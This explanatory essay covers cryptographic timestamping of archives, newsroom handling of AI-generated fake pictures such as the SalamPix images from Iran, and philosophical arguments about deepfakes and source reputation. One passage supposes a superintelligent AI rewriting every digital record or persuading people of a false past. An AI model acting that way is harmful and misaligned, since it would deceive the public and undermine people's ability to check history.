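The 50 terabytes of storage would have cost $375 to $725 at the disk prices of the time, which were $7.50 to $14.50 a terabyte. Including labour, spare copies and new material, the proposal's estimate was $10,000 to $100,000 a year. The proof for any one item would need about 40 hashes.

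### Signing and timestamping

A cryptographic timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain date, but nobody has to take an archive's or anyone else's word for it. People easily confuse timestamps with digital signatures, such as those in Content Credentials, which prove much more. Forging a signature is practically impossible if the method is sound and nobody has stolen the key, according to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026). If an archive signs a statement that a photograph dates from 1987, the signature proves that the archive made the statement, but not that the date is correct.

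An archive can combine signatures and timestamps. If it signs the statement about 1987 and timestamps the signature in 2023, it can prove that it was already making this claim in 2023. If a hostile government takes over the archive and its keys in 2030, the new managers can sign whatever they like, but they can't give their signatures a timestamp from 2023.

The archive can also prove that it made its signature after a certain date. For example, it timestamps the file on 20 January, includes that timestamp in the statement it signs, and timestamps the signature on 30 January. It must then have signed between those two dates. This is useful if the archive later turns out to have been dishonest before a certain date.

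Some people do not want proof of an email's authenticity to last. Google signs the email people send through it, so a thief who publishes someone's messages can prove they are authentic. The cryptographer Matthew Green has called on Google to publish its old keys, which would make stolen email deniable again by letting anyone forge an old signature. Timestamping the signatures before the keys came out would defeat this, because a later forgery could not have an earlier timestamp.

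### What critics said

Some readers of the 2023 proposal doubted that it would add much to the Internet Archive, which people already trust. One wrote that it would be very surprising to find that the archive had backdated anything. The proposer conceded that the benefit might be marginal for now, but said the timestamps were meant for a future in which that trust might no longer be justified. Someone could hack the archive, a government could put pressure on it, or an employee could change a record to protect a friend. The tampering at archive.today makes this reply more convincing, at least for archives with weaker reputations. The timestamps have to be made before any tampering, since later ones could cover files that someone had already changed.

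A more serious objection is that files also change for innocent reasons. If an image host recompresses its pictures to save space, every picture gets a new hash and no longer matches its timestamp. Correcting a typo in a blog post has the same effect. The proposer's answer was to prove the date of the old version and then argue that the difference doesn't matter. This works only if someone has kept the old version, since nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

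Storing the files costs far more than storing the hashes. A separate suggestion was to spread ten copies of the Library of Congress's digital collection, about 21 petabytes, among 20,000 to 30,000 volunteers with ten-terabyte drives. The drives alone would cost $10 million to $20 million.

Perceptual hashes are an alternative that tolerates small changes because they describe roughly what a picture looks like. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) cites two problems with them: some often fail to match nearly identical pictures, and people can get around others with changes the designers did not anticipate. The tolerance is also a risk for historical records. Changing 1864 to 1865 on the Lincoln letter altered only a few pixels in a scan of the page, so a hash that ignores slight recompression might also ignore the forgery.

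Critics also thought the budget far too low. A full-time engineer would cost $130,000 to $250,000 a year, and computing the hashes would require reading more than 100 petabytes of data, which would take about two and a half years over a single 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Todd avoided this in 2017 by using hashes that the Internet Archive had already computed. The proposer accepted that the estimate needed work. A large library could afford even ten times the original figure, so the cost seems a weaker objection than the lack of an institution willing to take on the project.

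A missing timestamp proves little while few people use timestamps. If someone presents a video in 2033 and says it dates from 2023, nobody should be surprised that it has no timestamp. As with a failed search for a deleted tweet, the absence would be strong evidence of fabrication only if most genuine videos had a timestamp.

Apps can increase the share of new recordings that have timestamps by adding them automatically. Slides from the software conference SFSCON (2025) list ProofMode, which helps people verify smartphone photos and videos, among the users of OpenTimestamps.

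### Timestamped fakes and old newspapers

A forger can use a timestamping service too. According to *TimeMark*, someone could save a chatbot's answer as a file and timestamp it like any other document. If somebody fabricates a memo and timestamps it today, the proof is valid because the memo did exist today. A forger could also timestamp a hundred memos that predict a hundred different scandals, wait to see which one happens, and show only the memo that fits. A timestamp on a single document is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless its owner had no chance to prepare alternatives.

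Timestamps make it harder to backdate a forgery. A photograph of a 1931 meeting fabricated this week can get a timestamp from this week, but not one from 2017. But a genuine 1931 photograph that an archive scans and timestamps this week gets the same date, so a historian still has to examine the print and its provenance to tell them apart. The proposal's supporters acknowledged that people might misread a 2023 timestamp on older material as the date it was created.

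### The AI companies as record-keepers

Shapiro and Mattmann propose that the companies that make generative AI protect old records. They argue that these companies have indexed much of the world's digital media, including newspaper archives, while collecting training data. The companies could record watermarked, time-stamped versions of the documents now, so that anyone could later compare a suspicious document's hash with that of the recorded version.

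Copyright would be less of an obstacle than it was for Google's book-scanning project, because the recorded versions would not have to be public. The companies would also have a reason to pay. Research suggested that models get worse when developers train them on AI-generated text, so a verified collection of older writing would be useful for training.

The essay says that such a record would make later forgeries "instantly detectable", which is too optimistic. An altered story from a recorded newspaper would fail to match, and the companies could show exactly what had changed because they would have the full text. But a new scan of a genuine page would also fail to match. So would a genuine letter that was in somebody's attic when the companies made their record, and so would a forged letter said to come from the same attic.

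The scheme also requires people to trust the AI companies, which would hold the only authoritative version and answer questions about it. The 2023 proposal avoids this by making the roots public. A company could keep the documents private and still publish a Merkle root of the whole collection. If it then changed a recorded document, the document would no longer match the root, although the company could still refuse to produce it.

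### When a hash function fails

A timestamp meant for historians has to last for many decades, but cryptographers sometimes find weaknesses in hash functions that people have relied on for years. For example, the Internet Archive used SHA-1 for its file hashes, and by 2017 researchers could feasibly produce two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Todd's *SHA1 Is Broken, But It's Still Good Enough for OpenTimestamps* presents a single timestamp proof that is valid for two different files.

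Todd nevertheless considers the date in such a proof reliable. The known attack on SHA-1, a collision attack, creates both files together, so both existed before the timestamp. To backdate a new file, a forger would need a preimage attack, which finds a file to match an existing hash and is much harder. Todd knew of only one well-known hash function, Snefru-2 from 1990, that such an attack had broken.

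SHA-1 timestamps no longer prove as much as they used to, as the essayist Gwern writes. Someone can prepare two versions of a contract with the same hash, timestamp that hash, and decide years later which version to produce. A forger can't do this with a newspaper scan that a library made and timestamped, because the forger had no part in creating the original file.

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies describe no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. They name no algorithms, so the statement is not evidence that hash functions, or the timestamps that depend on them, are weaker than people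 thought. It does show that AI can find flaws in cryptography already in use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that organisations should be able to replace an algorithm quickly instead of relying on any one.

Timestamps can be replaced this way if somebody acts in time. Suppose a library timestamped a file with SHA-256 in 2027, and by 2040 cryptographers have begun to doubt that the function is secure.

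1. The library takes the file and its 2027 proof together and hashes them with a newer function.
2. It timestamps the new hash in 2040, in a ledger or newspaper that does not depend on SHA-256.
3. In 2050 someone finds a way to construct files that match old SHA-256 hashes.
4. A historian checks the 2040 timestamp first. It shows that this file and this proof already existed in 2040, when nobody could have faked the match between them. The date of 2027 therefore still stands.

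When the library renews a timestamp, it has to hash the file again as well as the proof. If it renewed only the proof, a forger in 2050 could construct a different file to fit it. Renewing the timestamps of a large archive therefore means reading the entire collection again, and waiting until 2051 to do so would be too late.

A ledger can also fall out of use. *Future-Proof Digital Timestamping* (Johnson, 2021) suggested timestamping the Bitcoin blockchain inside whatever succeeds it, then repeating this for each later successor. A gap at any point would break the chain of timestamps. In *Why I Timestamped My Journal* (2024), Johnson thought an endless line of successors highly unlikely, but had renewed the journal's timestamp after converting its files from SHA-1 to the stronger SHA-2 family.

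One volunteer prepared for an extreme threat, a superintelligent AI that rewrites every digital record to suit its purposes, by timestamping the file lists of two pirate libraries. The libraries hold some 90 million scientific papers and 7 million books. The volunteer hashed the lists with two unrelated functions, SHA-512 and Blake3, in the hope that an attacker would have to break both. But OpenTimestamps then hashed everything with SHA-256, which became the weak point. The plan also requires people to preserve the books, lists and proofs, and to keep adding blocks to Bitcoin.

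Critics replied that an AI able to rewrite all physical evidence could also rewrite every copy of the ledger. A defender answered that the AI would also have to redo the computing behind the genuine ledger, or people could see that the false version had taken less computing to produce. Another critic thought the AI would instead persuade people of a false past, because that would be easier. People who were sure of their memories might then decide that any timestamped books contradicting them were wrong.

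## What do newsrooms do when a published record is wrong or fake?

A timestamped copy can show that an article has changed, but not whether the change was honest. Newspapers alter published articles every day, mostly to make them more accurate. Readers depend on the newsroom's disclosures to tell an honest change from a falsification, and the usual ways of handling a mistake differ a good deal in how much they disclose.

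| Practice | What the publisher does | What a later reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fixes a factual error and adds a note | The corrected version, usually with a description of the error |
| Update | Changes the text because there is more news | The latest version, sometimes with the time of the change |
| Retraction | Withdraws its support for a whole article or picture | A notice, sometimes with the original below it |
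| Kill notice | As a news agency, tells its clients to stop using an item | Often nothing, because the notice goes to newsrooms |
| Unpublishing | Takes an item off its website | An error page or a short notice |

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, tells its staff to label corrections of factual errors as corrections and to avoid softer words such as "clarifies" or "recasts", so later readers can see that an earlier version was wrong. Under its editorial guidelines, the BBC expects to keep online material available permanently and removes it only in exceptional cases. dpa (2026), the German news agency, generally prohibits AI-generated photos and videos in news. The ban works only if someone recognises the material as AI-generated, and early in 2026 several agencies, including dpa's own picture service, failed to recognise AI-generated pictures.

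### Fake pictures from Iran

Most European newspapers have no photographer in Tehran, so they buy pictures from news agencies, which often get them from other agencies. During the war with Iran, pictures from an Iranian agency called SalamPix, several of them fake, reached at least ten German newsrooms and a Dutch one this way. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) describe the route in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), as does The Decoder in *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*.

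1. An Iranian photographer took pictures from a platform that belongs to the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces with its own propaganda units. The photographer later admitted feeding them into the agency's system without labelling them.
2. SalamPix supplied its pictures to Abaca Press, an established French agency.
3. Abaca passed them to agencies in other countries, among them dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago in Germany and ANP in the Netherlands.
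4. Newsrooms took them from those agencies. The Dutch news service RTL Nieuws used three, which it got from ANP. The German magazine Der Spiegel got its pictures from the three German agencies.

The photographer's admission does not account for every fake. One AI-generated picture shows a man in black with a gun, and its caption described Iranian security forces firing on protesters in Tehran on 8 January. The Revolutionary Guards had little reason to invent evidence against their own side, so someone may have made the picture just to sell it.

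Every agency along the way should have checked whether a picture was genuine and whether it showed what the caption claimed. They didn't because there are too many pictures to check, according to Paul Melcher, a former picture agency executive, in Kaptur. ANP handles about 60,000 pictures a day from 129 partner agencies, and spending one minute on each would occupy 125 people for a full eight-hour shift. DW receives 140,000 a day. Agencies therefore vet a supplier once and then treat whatever it sends as verified.

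Under agency privilege, a principle German courts have accepted for decades, a publisher that takes material from a reputable news agency is not normally liable if the material turns out to be false. The protection ends when the publisher has a concrete reason to doubt the material, and the publisher must remove the item quickly after the agency issues a kill notice.

A forger who went through SalamPix had to deceive only one supplier, so finding the same picture in ten respected publications doesn't mean it passed ten independent checks.

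### How the fakes came to light

The Belgian news agency Belga was the first to doubt the pictures, and it alerted ANP. ANP examined their metadata (information stored with a file, such as the time and the camera used). It also ran forensic checks and found several signs that some pictures were not authentic. In early March it removed about 1,000 SalamPix photographs from its database and warned RTL.

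RTL took down its three pictures and told readers which ones it had removed and why. Der Spiegel sent five suspicious pictures to Neuramancer, a German image-forensics company. Neuramancer classified three as probably AI-generated: an Iranian aircraft carrier seen from the air, Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, contained traces of the AI image tool Flux 2. Neuramancer found no signs of AI in the fifth, which showed Iranian schoolgirls.

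Der Spiegel removed several pictures, disclosed that they were most likely AI-generated or AI-manipulated, and promised an internal review. It also reported that other publications were affected, including *Die Zeit*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and DW. DW then searched its own coverage, removed every SalamPix picture and put a correction under each article it had changed. The German agencies blocked SalamPix, and agencies sent kill notices to their clients.

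Melcher points out that the fakes were traced and withdrawn through the same chain that had spread them. Agencies have this advantage over social media because they know which newsrooms licensed a picture and can warn them, whereas nobody has a list of the people who saved a fake from Telegram.

The older pictures are less reassuring. After the scandal broke, DW looked at SalamPix's earlier work and found a photograph that supposedly shows a protest in the city of Mahabad in November 2022. Several people in it have deformed hands and one has a distorted face, which were common faults in AI images at that time. If DW is right, the fake probably went unnoticed for more than three years, and DW only looked because later pictures had discredited the supplier. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also found irregularities in older SalamPix pictures. (DW's published evidence for the Mahabad picture consists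 of visible flaws, which is weaker than the traces of a specific tool that Neuramancer found in the explosion.)

Melcher compares the affair with earlier scandals and concludes that the chain has "almost always" caught itself. Nobody can know this, because the comparison can't include fakes that were never detected. Outsiders also caught some of the fakes. In 2006 the photographer Adnan Hajj darkened the smoke over Beirut in a picture for Reuters, and bloggers noticed the copied patches. In 2008 Agence France-Presse distributed a picture from the Revolutionary Guards with an extra missile added to hide a misfire. The New York Times exposed it within a day.

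In a 2026 survey of 534 people in the German picture industry, Lars Bauernschmitt of the Hochschule Hannover found that 23.6 per cent of media outlets had, to their knowledge, published AI-generated content by accident, up from 18.6 per cent a year earlier.

Some German magazines have reportedly started asking agencies to accept full liability for any fake that gets through. Melcher objects that if one company bears all the responsibility, the others have less reason to look closely. The affair partly supports this objection, because the first warning came from one agency to another.

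### A thousand pictures for a few fakes

ANP suspected that some, but not all, of the 1,000 photographs it removed were fake. The reports by Baig and Kietzmann and by The Decoder describe fewer than ten fakes individually. The rest may well include more fakes, but many could be genuine.

Removing everything was still a reasonable decision in March. ANP no longer had reason to trust the supplier. Checking each picture would have taken a long time during a war, and the tools for doing so cannot reliably confirm that a genuine picture is genuine. Reuters made a similar choice in 2006, when it withdrew all 920 of Hajj's photographs after finding that he had altered two.

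But the loss to the historical record could be considerable. Professional photographs from inside Iran are scarce, and a SalamPix picture may be the only one of a particular funeral or street. If it disappears along with the fakes, historians lose evidence that nobody has shown to be false.

The removal could also mislead people about the pictures that survive elsewhere. If a genuine SalamPix photograph of a protest is still on a website, someone who wants to deny the protest can truthfully say that a national news agency withdrew the photograph during a scandal about AI fakes. To prevent this, an agency's notice should distinguish pictures the agency found to be fake from pictures it removed because it no longer trusts the supplier. RTL came close to this by listing individual pictures and its reasons, though that is far easier with three pictures than with a thousand.

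### The Princess of Wales photograph

On 10 March 2024, Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, the Princess of Wales, with her three children. It was the first official picture of her since an operation in January, and came after much speculation about her health. That evening AP, Reuters, Agence France-Presse and Getty Images told their clients to stop using it, an instruction known as a kill notice. AP said the source appeared to have manipulated the image. One visible fault was in the sleeve by Princess Charlotte's left hand.

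The next day Catherine apologised and said she had edited the photograph. The palace did not release the original, so outsiders could not check how much she had changed.

The agencies acted within hours, but their notices covered only their own clients. The picture stayed on the couple's social media accounts, and newspapers printed it again with circles around the suspicious parts. A later reader can easily find the picture, the agencies' reasons and the admission because the withdrawal was a big story. A kill notice for an obscure picture of a provincial council would leave much less of a record.

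Phil Chetwynd, the global news director of Agence France-Presse, said at the time that the agency withdrew a picture because of manipulation perhaps once a year. Earlier cases involved the North Korean and Iranian news agencies.

### Changes that nobody announces

The newsrooms and agencies in all of these cases announced what they had done, but newspapers also make stealth edits, which they don't announce. In March 2016 the New York Times published an article about Senator Bernie Sanders, then a presidential candidate, headlined "Bernie Sanders Scored Victories for Years via Legislative Side Doors". Within hours editors had changed the headline to "Via Legislative Side Doors, Bernie Sanders Won Modest Victories" and added paragraphs casting doubt on whether his methods would work for a president. The article carried no note about the changes. Margaret Sullivan, who took up readers' complaints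 at the paper, criticised how editors had handled them.

Readers could document the changes with NewsDiffs, a website that two programmers and a former New York Times reporter built in 2012.

1. A program collected the links on the front pages of several large news sites.
2. It downloaded each article and kept the headline, byline and text, without the advertisements and menus.
3. It returned later and downloaded the article again. If the text had changed, it saved the new version with the time.
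4. A reader could then put any two versions side by side, with deleted words in one colour and added words in another.

A tracker like this misses any edit made before its first visit and any edit reversed between two visits. NewsDiffs also checked articles less often as they aged, which saves computing because most edits happen on the first day. But someone who wants to falsify the past is more likely to edit an article years later, when a tracker of this kind has stopped checking it. To find those edits, a reader needs old snapshots. The Wayback Machine has a tool that highlights the differences between two snapshots of a page, provided it saved the page both before and after the edit.

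For *Verba Volant, Scripta Volant* (2022), Guo, Kondracki and colleagues followed about 411,000 articles from major American news sites for six months in 2021 and found that 7.5 per cent had their headline changed at least once after publication. About half of the changes went beyond spelling and grammar. Just under a quarter of those gave readers very different information, which affected at most about one in ninety of the articles followed.

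These figures show that differences between two copies of a news page are common and usually innocent, so a historian who finds one has to look at what changed. The figures don't measure dishonesty, because they include ordinary updates such as a new death toll after an earthquake. They also don't show how many changes the sites disclosed, although websites seldom add a note about a new headline.

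A missing correction is also poor evidence that an article was accurate. For *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), Scott Maier asked people who appeared in stories in ten American newspapers whether the stories contained mistakes. They identified factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the newspapers had published corrections for fewer than 2 per cent of them. Some of the errors may have been matters of opinion, and many of the people may never have complained to the paper. Even so, nearly all of these stories went into the archive without a warning.

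### Delete or label?

Some mistakes affect only a sentence. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list for the trade magazine Press Gazette, includes a New York Times article that presented an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation. Deleting the whole article would be excessive, but silently replacing the quotation would not be enough, because other writers may already have copied it. A reader who finds it elsewhere and checks the New York Times article needs a note there to learn that the quotation was false.

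When a problem affects a whole article, newsrooms often delete it. The Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT for editing, which its rules forbade, and published an article explaining the decision. Tobitt also shows a Guardian page where the only explanation is that the newspaper removed the article "for editorial reasons". Readers can't tell from this whether the facts were wrong, the author was invented, or the writer had broken a rule.

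An article can break a newsroom's rules and still be accurate. Crikey objected to how the writer had worked. Even if every fact in the articles was right, a historian who wants to use them now has to find a copy elsewhere.

*Visuelle Fake-News* (Kräher, 2026) reports that Upday, an automated news portal owned by the German publisher Axel Springer, illustrated many of its AI-written articles with AI images, some of them misleading. After the media magazine Übermedien asked about the images in August, Upday's staff began finding and removing them all. On 19 August many articles had no picture. Removing the images stops them from misleading new readers, but anyone who wants to study what earlier readers saw will need an archived copy.

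The case for deletion is strongest for pictures. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), the fact-checker Alexios Mantzarlis describes people scrolling past AI images of the Iran war without paying much attention, but keeping them in the back of their minds whether or not they look realistic. A label may not help much, because people can remember the picture and forget the warning. Anyone can also crop out the label and repost the picture. Mantzarlis wants platforms to use both takedowns and labels against deliberate fakes.

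Historians have good reasons to want the fakes kept. Suppose that in 2050 a historian finds a screenshot of a Der Spiegel article with the picture of the aircraft carrier. If the magazine had deleted the picture without saying so, the screenshot would look forged because it wouldn't match the article online. Silent deletion would also help forgers, who could invent a screenshot and claim that Der Spiegel had quietly changed the article. The magazine's public admission makes historians less likely to reject the real screenshot or believe a forged one.

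Keeping a fake also lets others check the verdict. DW may be wrong about the Mahabad picture, and a better detector might settle the question in ten years, but only if a good copy still exists. If every agency deletes its copy, researchers will have only the compressed versions on social media.

DW and Der Spiegel both removed fakes from their ordinary coverage and republished some of them in reports about the affair. DW put its warning on the picture itself, so a screenshot includes it. The Decoder shows that Der Spiegel added "[KI]", the German abbreviation for AI, to the credit line of the aircraft carrier picture, but that label is lost when someone saves only the picture. DW's method is better for pictures that people are likely to share, although the warning covers part of the evidence.

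A newsroom can avoid most of this conflict by removing the fake from the article, describing it in a correction, and storing the original file where researchers can ask for it. Human Rights Watch and the investigative group Bellingcat already preserve digital evidence for possible court cases. The correction could also include the hash of the removed file, so that anyone who later found an exact copy could confirm that it was the withdrawn picture without the newsroom publishing it again.

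## Why might source reputation matter more than detecting fakes?

A magazine that admits to publishing fake pictures, as Der Spiegel did, loses some credibility, but it would probably lose more if a rival caught it deleting them in secret. Incentives like this support an argument that people could go on checking the past even if nobody could tell a fake recording from a real one by examining it:

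1. Text has always been easy to fake, because a false sentence looks just like a true one.
2. People learn about the past from text anyway, because they judge it largely by who vouches for it.
3. People can judge photographs and recordings in the same way.
4. Some institutions have good reason not to lie, because somebody would probably catch them and they would lose a great deal.
5. People can therefore keep checking the past by relying on these institutions, however good fakes become.

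The first two premises are hard to dispute. Philosophers disagree about the third, mainly about how much people would lose by treating a recording like a text. The fourth is true of only some institutions. If the argument works, reputation has an advantage over detection, because detectors become less reliable as fakes improve, while a newspaper's reasons for honesty stay much the same.

### Less information in every video

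Nobody has time to verify everything, so people need some sources they can trust without checking, as the philosopher Don Fallis points out in *Seeing is not believing*. Video has been one of these sources, but Fallis (2020) argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that deepfakes reduce the information videos carry.

*Deepest Fakes*, a law review article by Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), explains the technical meaning of "information" used here. A recording carries more information when its likelihood ratio is higher, as in the example of the photograph of a secret meeting. Deepfakes lower this ratio even for genuine videos.

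But the ratio also depends on who shows the video. The fall from 100 to 2 in that example might be realistic for videos on anonymous accounts. A broadcaster that phones witnesses and knows its camera operators would do better. Suppose the evening news shows half of all real events of some kind. Before deepfakes it also showed one in 1,000 alleged events that never happened, and now it shows one in 500. Its ratio has fallen from 500 to 250, so its footage is still very strong evidence.

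Fallis similarly suggests that viewers can look for videos that still carry a lot of information, such as those on the evening news, which has to follow certain norms even without a law against deepfakes. Forgers can respond by hiding where a video came from.

### Recordings as a check on testimony

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) is more worried, because people also use recordings to keep each other honest. Most knowledge comes from testimony, or what other people say or write. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is sincere and knows the subject, and a speaker who keeps misleading them gets a reputation as a liar or an idiot. Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for this system and thinks they support it in two ways.

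Sometimes a recording corrects false testimony directly. In 1974 President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation, and resigned within weeks. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexual harassment. Fukuda denied it, even after she released a recording from her phone. He said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only ever heard his own voice through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon had to resign.

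More often, Rini argues, the mere possibility of a recording makes people careful about what they report. A witness to a street accident knows that a security camera or a stranger's phone may have filmed it. This applies mostly to public events, since few people expect anyone to record their conversations at home.

Rini mainly fears that people will stop believing any recording, which would be worse than believing a few fakes. A "backstop crisis" begins when a politician dismisses an important recording as a deepfake and experts argue for weeks without settling whether it is one. After several of these crises, people would trust recordings no more than they trust paintings.

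Rini illustrates the difference with Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of a Greek temple in Sicily. The view seemed wrong to Rini, who had been there, and a photograph settled the matter by showing that the temple and the city do not line up as Klenze painted them. If people trusted the photograph only as far as they trusted the photographer, it would have been just another person's testimony and could not have settled anything.

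On a related account, deepfakes first damage trust in recording technology itself. People normally believe what a recording shows unless they have a reason not to. Once deepfakes remove that default, a recording's credibility depends partly on its source, as the credibility of testimony or a handmade picture does.

This is close to the third premise of the reputation argument, though the people who reach it regard it as bad news. They agree that people can judge recordings by their source, but they argue that recordings used to do something that testimony cannot.

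### The comparison with Photoshop

Jeffrey Westling, a technology policy analyst, has compared deepfakes with Photoshop, which made photographs easy to alter but did not make them useless as evidence. People learned to consider a picture's context, and on this view they will learn to do the same with video.

Rini gives four reasons why video may be different from still pictures. One is that people find moving pictures more gripping, so losing faith in them may be more disorienting. Another is that machine learning lets people flood the public with contradictory fakes, until many give up trying to work out what is true.

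The third reason is that a forger can now respond to a challenge by quickly fabricating more evidence. In 2016 a reporter said that Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, had grabbed her arm. The campaign replied that no camera had captured it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles that showed him grabbing her arm. The videos were convincing because nobody at the time could have faked two matching ones so quickly.

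Rini's fourth reason, and perhaps the most important, is that people may have coped with Photoshop only because they could check photographs against video. When a strange photograph of Joe Biden and his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist looked for footage of the same moment. If video becomes unreliable too, people can no longer rely on it to check photographs.

This last reason is less persuasive for older history. The earliest surviving film dates from 1888, and most events of the following century were never filmed. Historians who doubt a photograph from 1926 usually compare it with other prints and with documents, as David King did, so they have never relied much on this backstop.

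### How newspapers stopped faking photographs

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks Rini starts from a mistake about recordings. A person who believes a photograph relies on everyone who designed the camera, took the picture, edited it and published it. The photograph is trustworthy if they generally follow good rules. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who says trust in news photography has survived because manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished". On this view, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat less reliable, but they don't turn recordings into a different kind of evidence.

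The history of newspapers supports this. From the 1840s to the 1880s, most photographs in illustrated papers were hand-drawn copies, often embellished. Printers kept retouching pictures after they could reproduce photographs directly. "Everybody 'fakes'," the editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898, and in 1902 a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America that he admired "legitimate faking".

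Habgood-Coote draws on the historian Andie Tucher to explain what changed. Reporters in the 1880s often invented details to add colour to a story. By the late 1890s journalists were presenting themselves as professionals committed to facts, and "fake", once a neutral word for a technique, had become an insult. News photographers later built trust in the same way. They had no tool for detecting fakes, but they made sure that faking could ruin a colleague's reputation.

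The change was slow and incomplete. In the 1920s and 1930s the New York Evening Graphic was still illustrating news stories with "composographs", pictures assembled from staged photographs. Earlier fakes also stayed in circulation. After the defeat of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert photographed actors posing as its supporters committing atrocities, pasted real supporters' heads onto them and sold the results with dates and lists of names. A historian in the 1930s realised that the events were staged but still took the pictures for unaltered photographs. The New York World had raised this problem in 1869, during a scandal over spirit photographs, when it asked what confusion such fakes would "entail on the historian of future times".

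People often expose a fraud without finding any flaw in the forged item. John Drewe's former wife reported him to the authorities, and the Iranian photographer admitted feeding unlabelled pictures into SalamPix's system. Diamantis and colleagues object that professional norms are very hard to enforce against fakes that nobody can detect. They are partly right, because perfect fakes would make exposure less likely, though not impossible.

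In *Pyrite or Panic?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Wilde (2025) concludes that people can build better institutional backstops instead of digital ones. This gives institutions the role that Rini gave to recordings. In a podcast interview, *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), he discusses how law and policy could respond in a less technology-centred way.

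### When lying pays

The fourth premise says that some institutions have good reason to be honest. A simple model shows when this is true. Lying pays if

gain from the lie > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose a newspaper would gain 1 unit by falsifying an old article, perhaps as a favour to an advertiser, and would lose 50 if anyone found out. The newspaper benefits from lying only if the chance of exposure is below 1 in 50. The loss can be so much larger than the gain because readers who learn of one falsified article will doubt the rest of the archive.

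Independent copies raise the chance of exposure. Suppose each copy outside the newspaper's control brings a 0.5 per cent chance that somebody will compare it with the new version and publish the difference. With n such copies, the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

| Independent copies | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.25 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.99% | 0.99 | Just |
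| 5 | 2.5% | 1.24 | No |
| 20 | 9.5% | 4.77 | No |

So a few copies can keep a newspaper honest, even if hardly anybody looks at them. The newspaper also cannot be sure how many copies exist, because any reader may have saved one.

The threat of exposure deters lying less when exposure is delayed, because an editor may care much less about a scandal that breaks in twenty years, after retirement. If the editor values future losses at 5 per cent less for each year of delay, a loss of 50 in twenty years counts as only about 18 today. A lie that gains the editor 1 is then worthwhile as long as the chance of exposure is below about 5.6 per cent. People who falsify records that nobody will check for decades, as Stalin's retouchers did, have little reason to fear being exposed by historians.

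The model accounts for lies but not for mistakes. The German newsrooms that published SalamPix's pictures did so despite having strong reasons to avoid fakes. Reputation gives an institution a reason to check its material, but it doesn't provide enough staff to check every picture.

### Sources with little to lose

The same calculation shows where reputation fails. The numbers in this table are again only illustrations.

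| Source | Gain from a lie | Loss if exposed | Lying pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established newspaper | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Newspaper about to close | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Anonymous website | 1 | 0.1 | Always pays |
| Government hiding a massacre | 100 | 50 | Always pays |

The owner of an anonymous website can abandon it after a scandal and start another for the price of a web address. A newspaper that is about to close has few future readers to lose. Someone can also buy an old name and use up its reputation, as Web Orange did with TUAW. When the site published bad articles under the names of the writers who had earned that reputation, those writers suffered.

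A government may gain so much from a lie that even certain exposure would not deter it. It can also make exposure less likely by arresting witnesses or closing archives, and it may control the institution that people would normally trust.

Even in an honest institution, the person who lies often doesn't bear the consequences. A photographer who sells a fake keeps the fee, while most of the damage falls on the agency and the newspapers that used the picture. An institution has to punish staff and suppliers who lie before its reputation can influence what they do.

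A forger with no reputation to lose can also imitate a reputable source. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* warns that AI can cheaply produce a working website, a plausible history for its web address and false records of the organisation behind it. Harris (2022) describes reliable sources on the internet as surrounded by many counterfeits.

In 2021, the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris suggested a partial remedy, which Diamantis and colleagues discuss. Viewers who see a TikTok clip of a CNN presenter introducing a shocking video can go to CNN and check whether the channel showed it. This helps viewers but not CNN, which still has to decide whether to believe the informant who sent in the video. The newspapers that bought from SalamPix had the same problem.

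A source with a long history is harder to counterfeit. A forger could make a convincing website for an invented newspaper in a day, but couldn't get bound volumes from the 1950s into several libraries in that time. So a historian checking a claim about the distant past can examine the source's history as well as the record.

### Undetectable fakes in court

Diamantis and colleagues test the argument on the hardest case. They imagine "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and which nobody can tell from real recordings by any test of their content. They place these fakes in a trial, where there is very little trust and each side has a strong motive to deceive. A court could face two contradictory videos, with nothing in either to show which is false.

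They answer that courts have always had this problem with witnesses. Lying is easy, and people who try to tell lies from truth are right only about 54 per cent of the time, with specialists doing little better. The average score in Pavão's test of AI-generated images was also 54 per cent.

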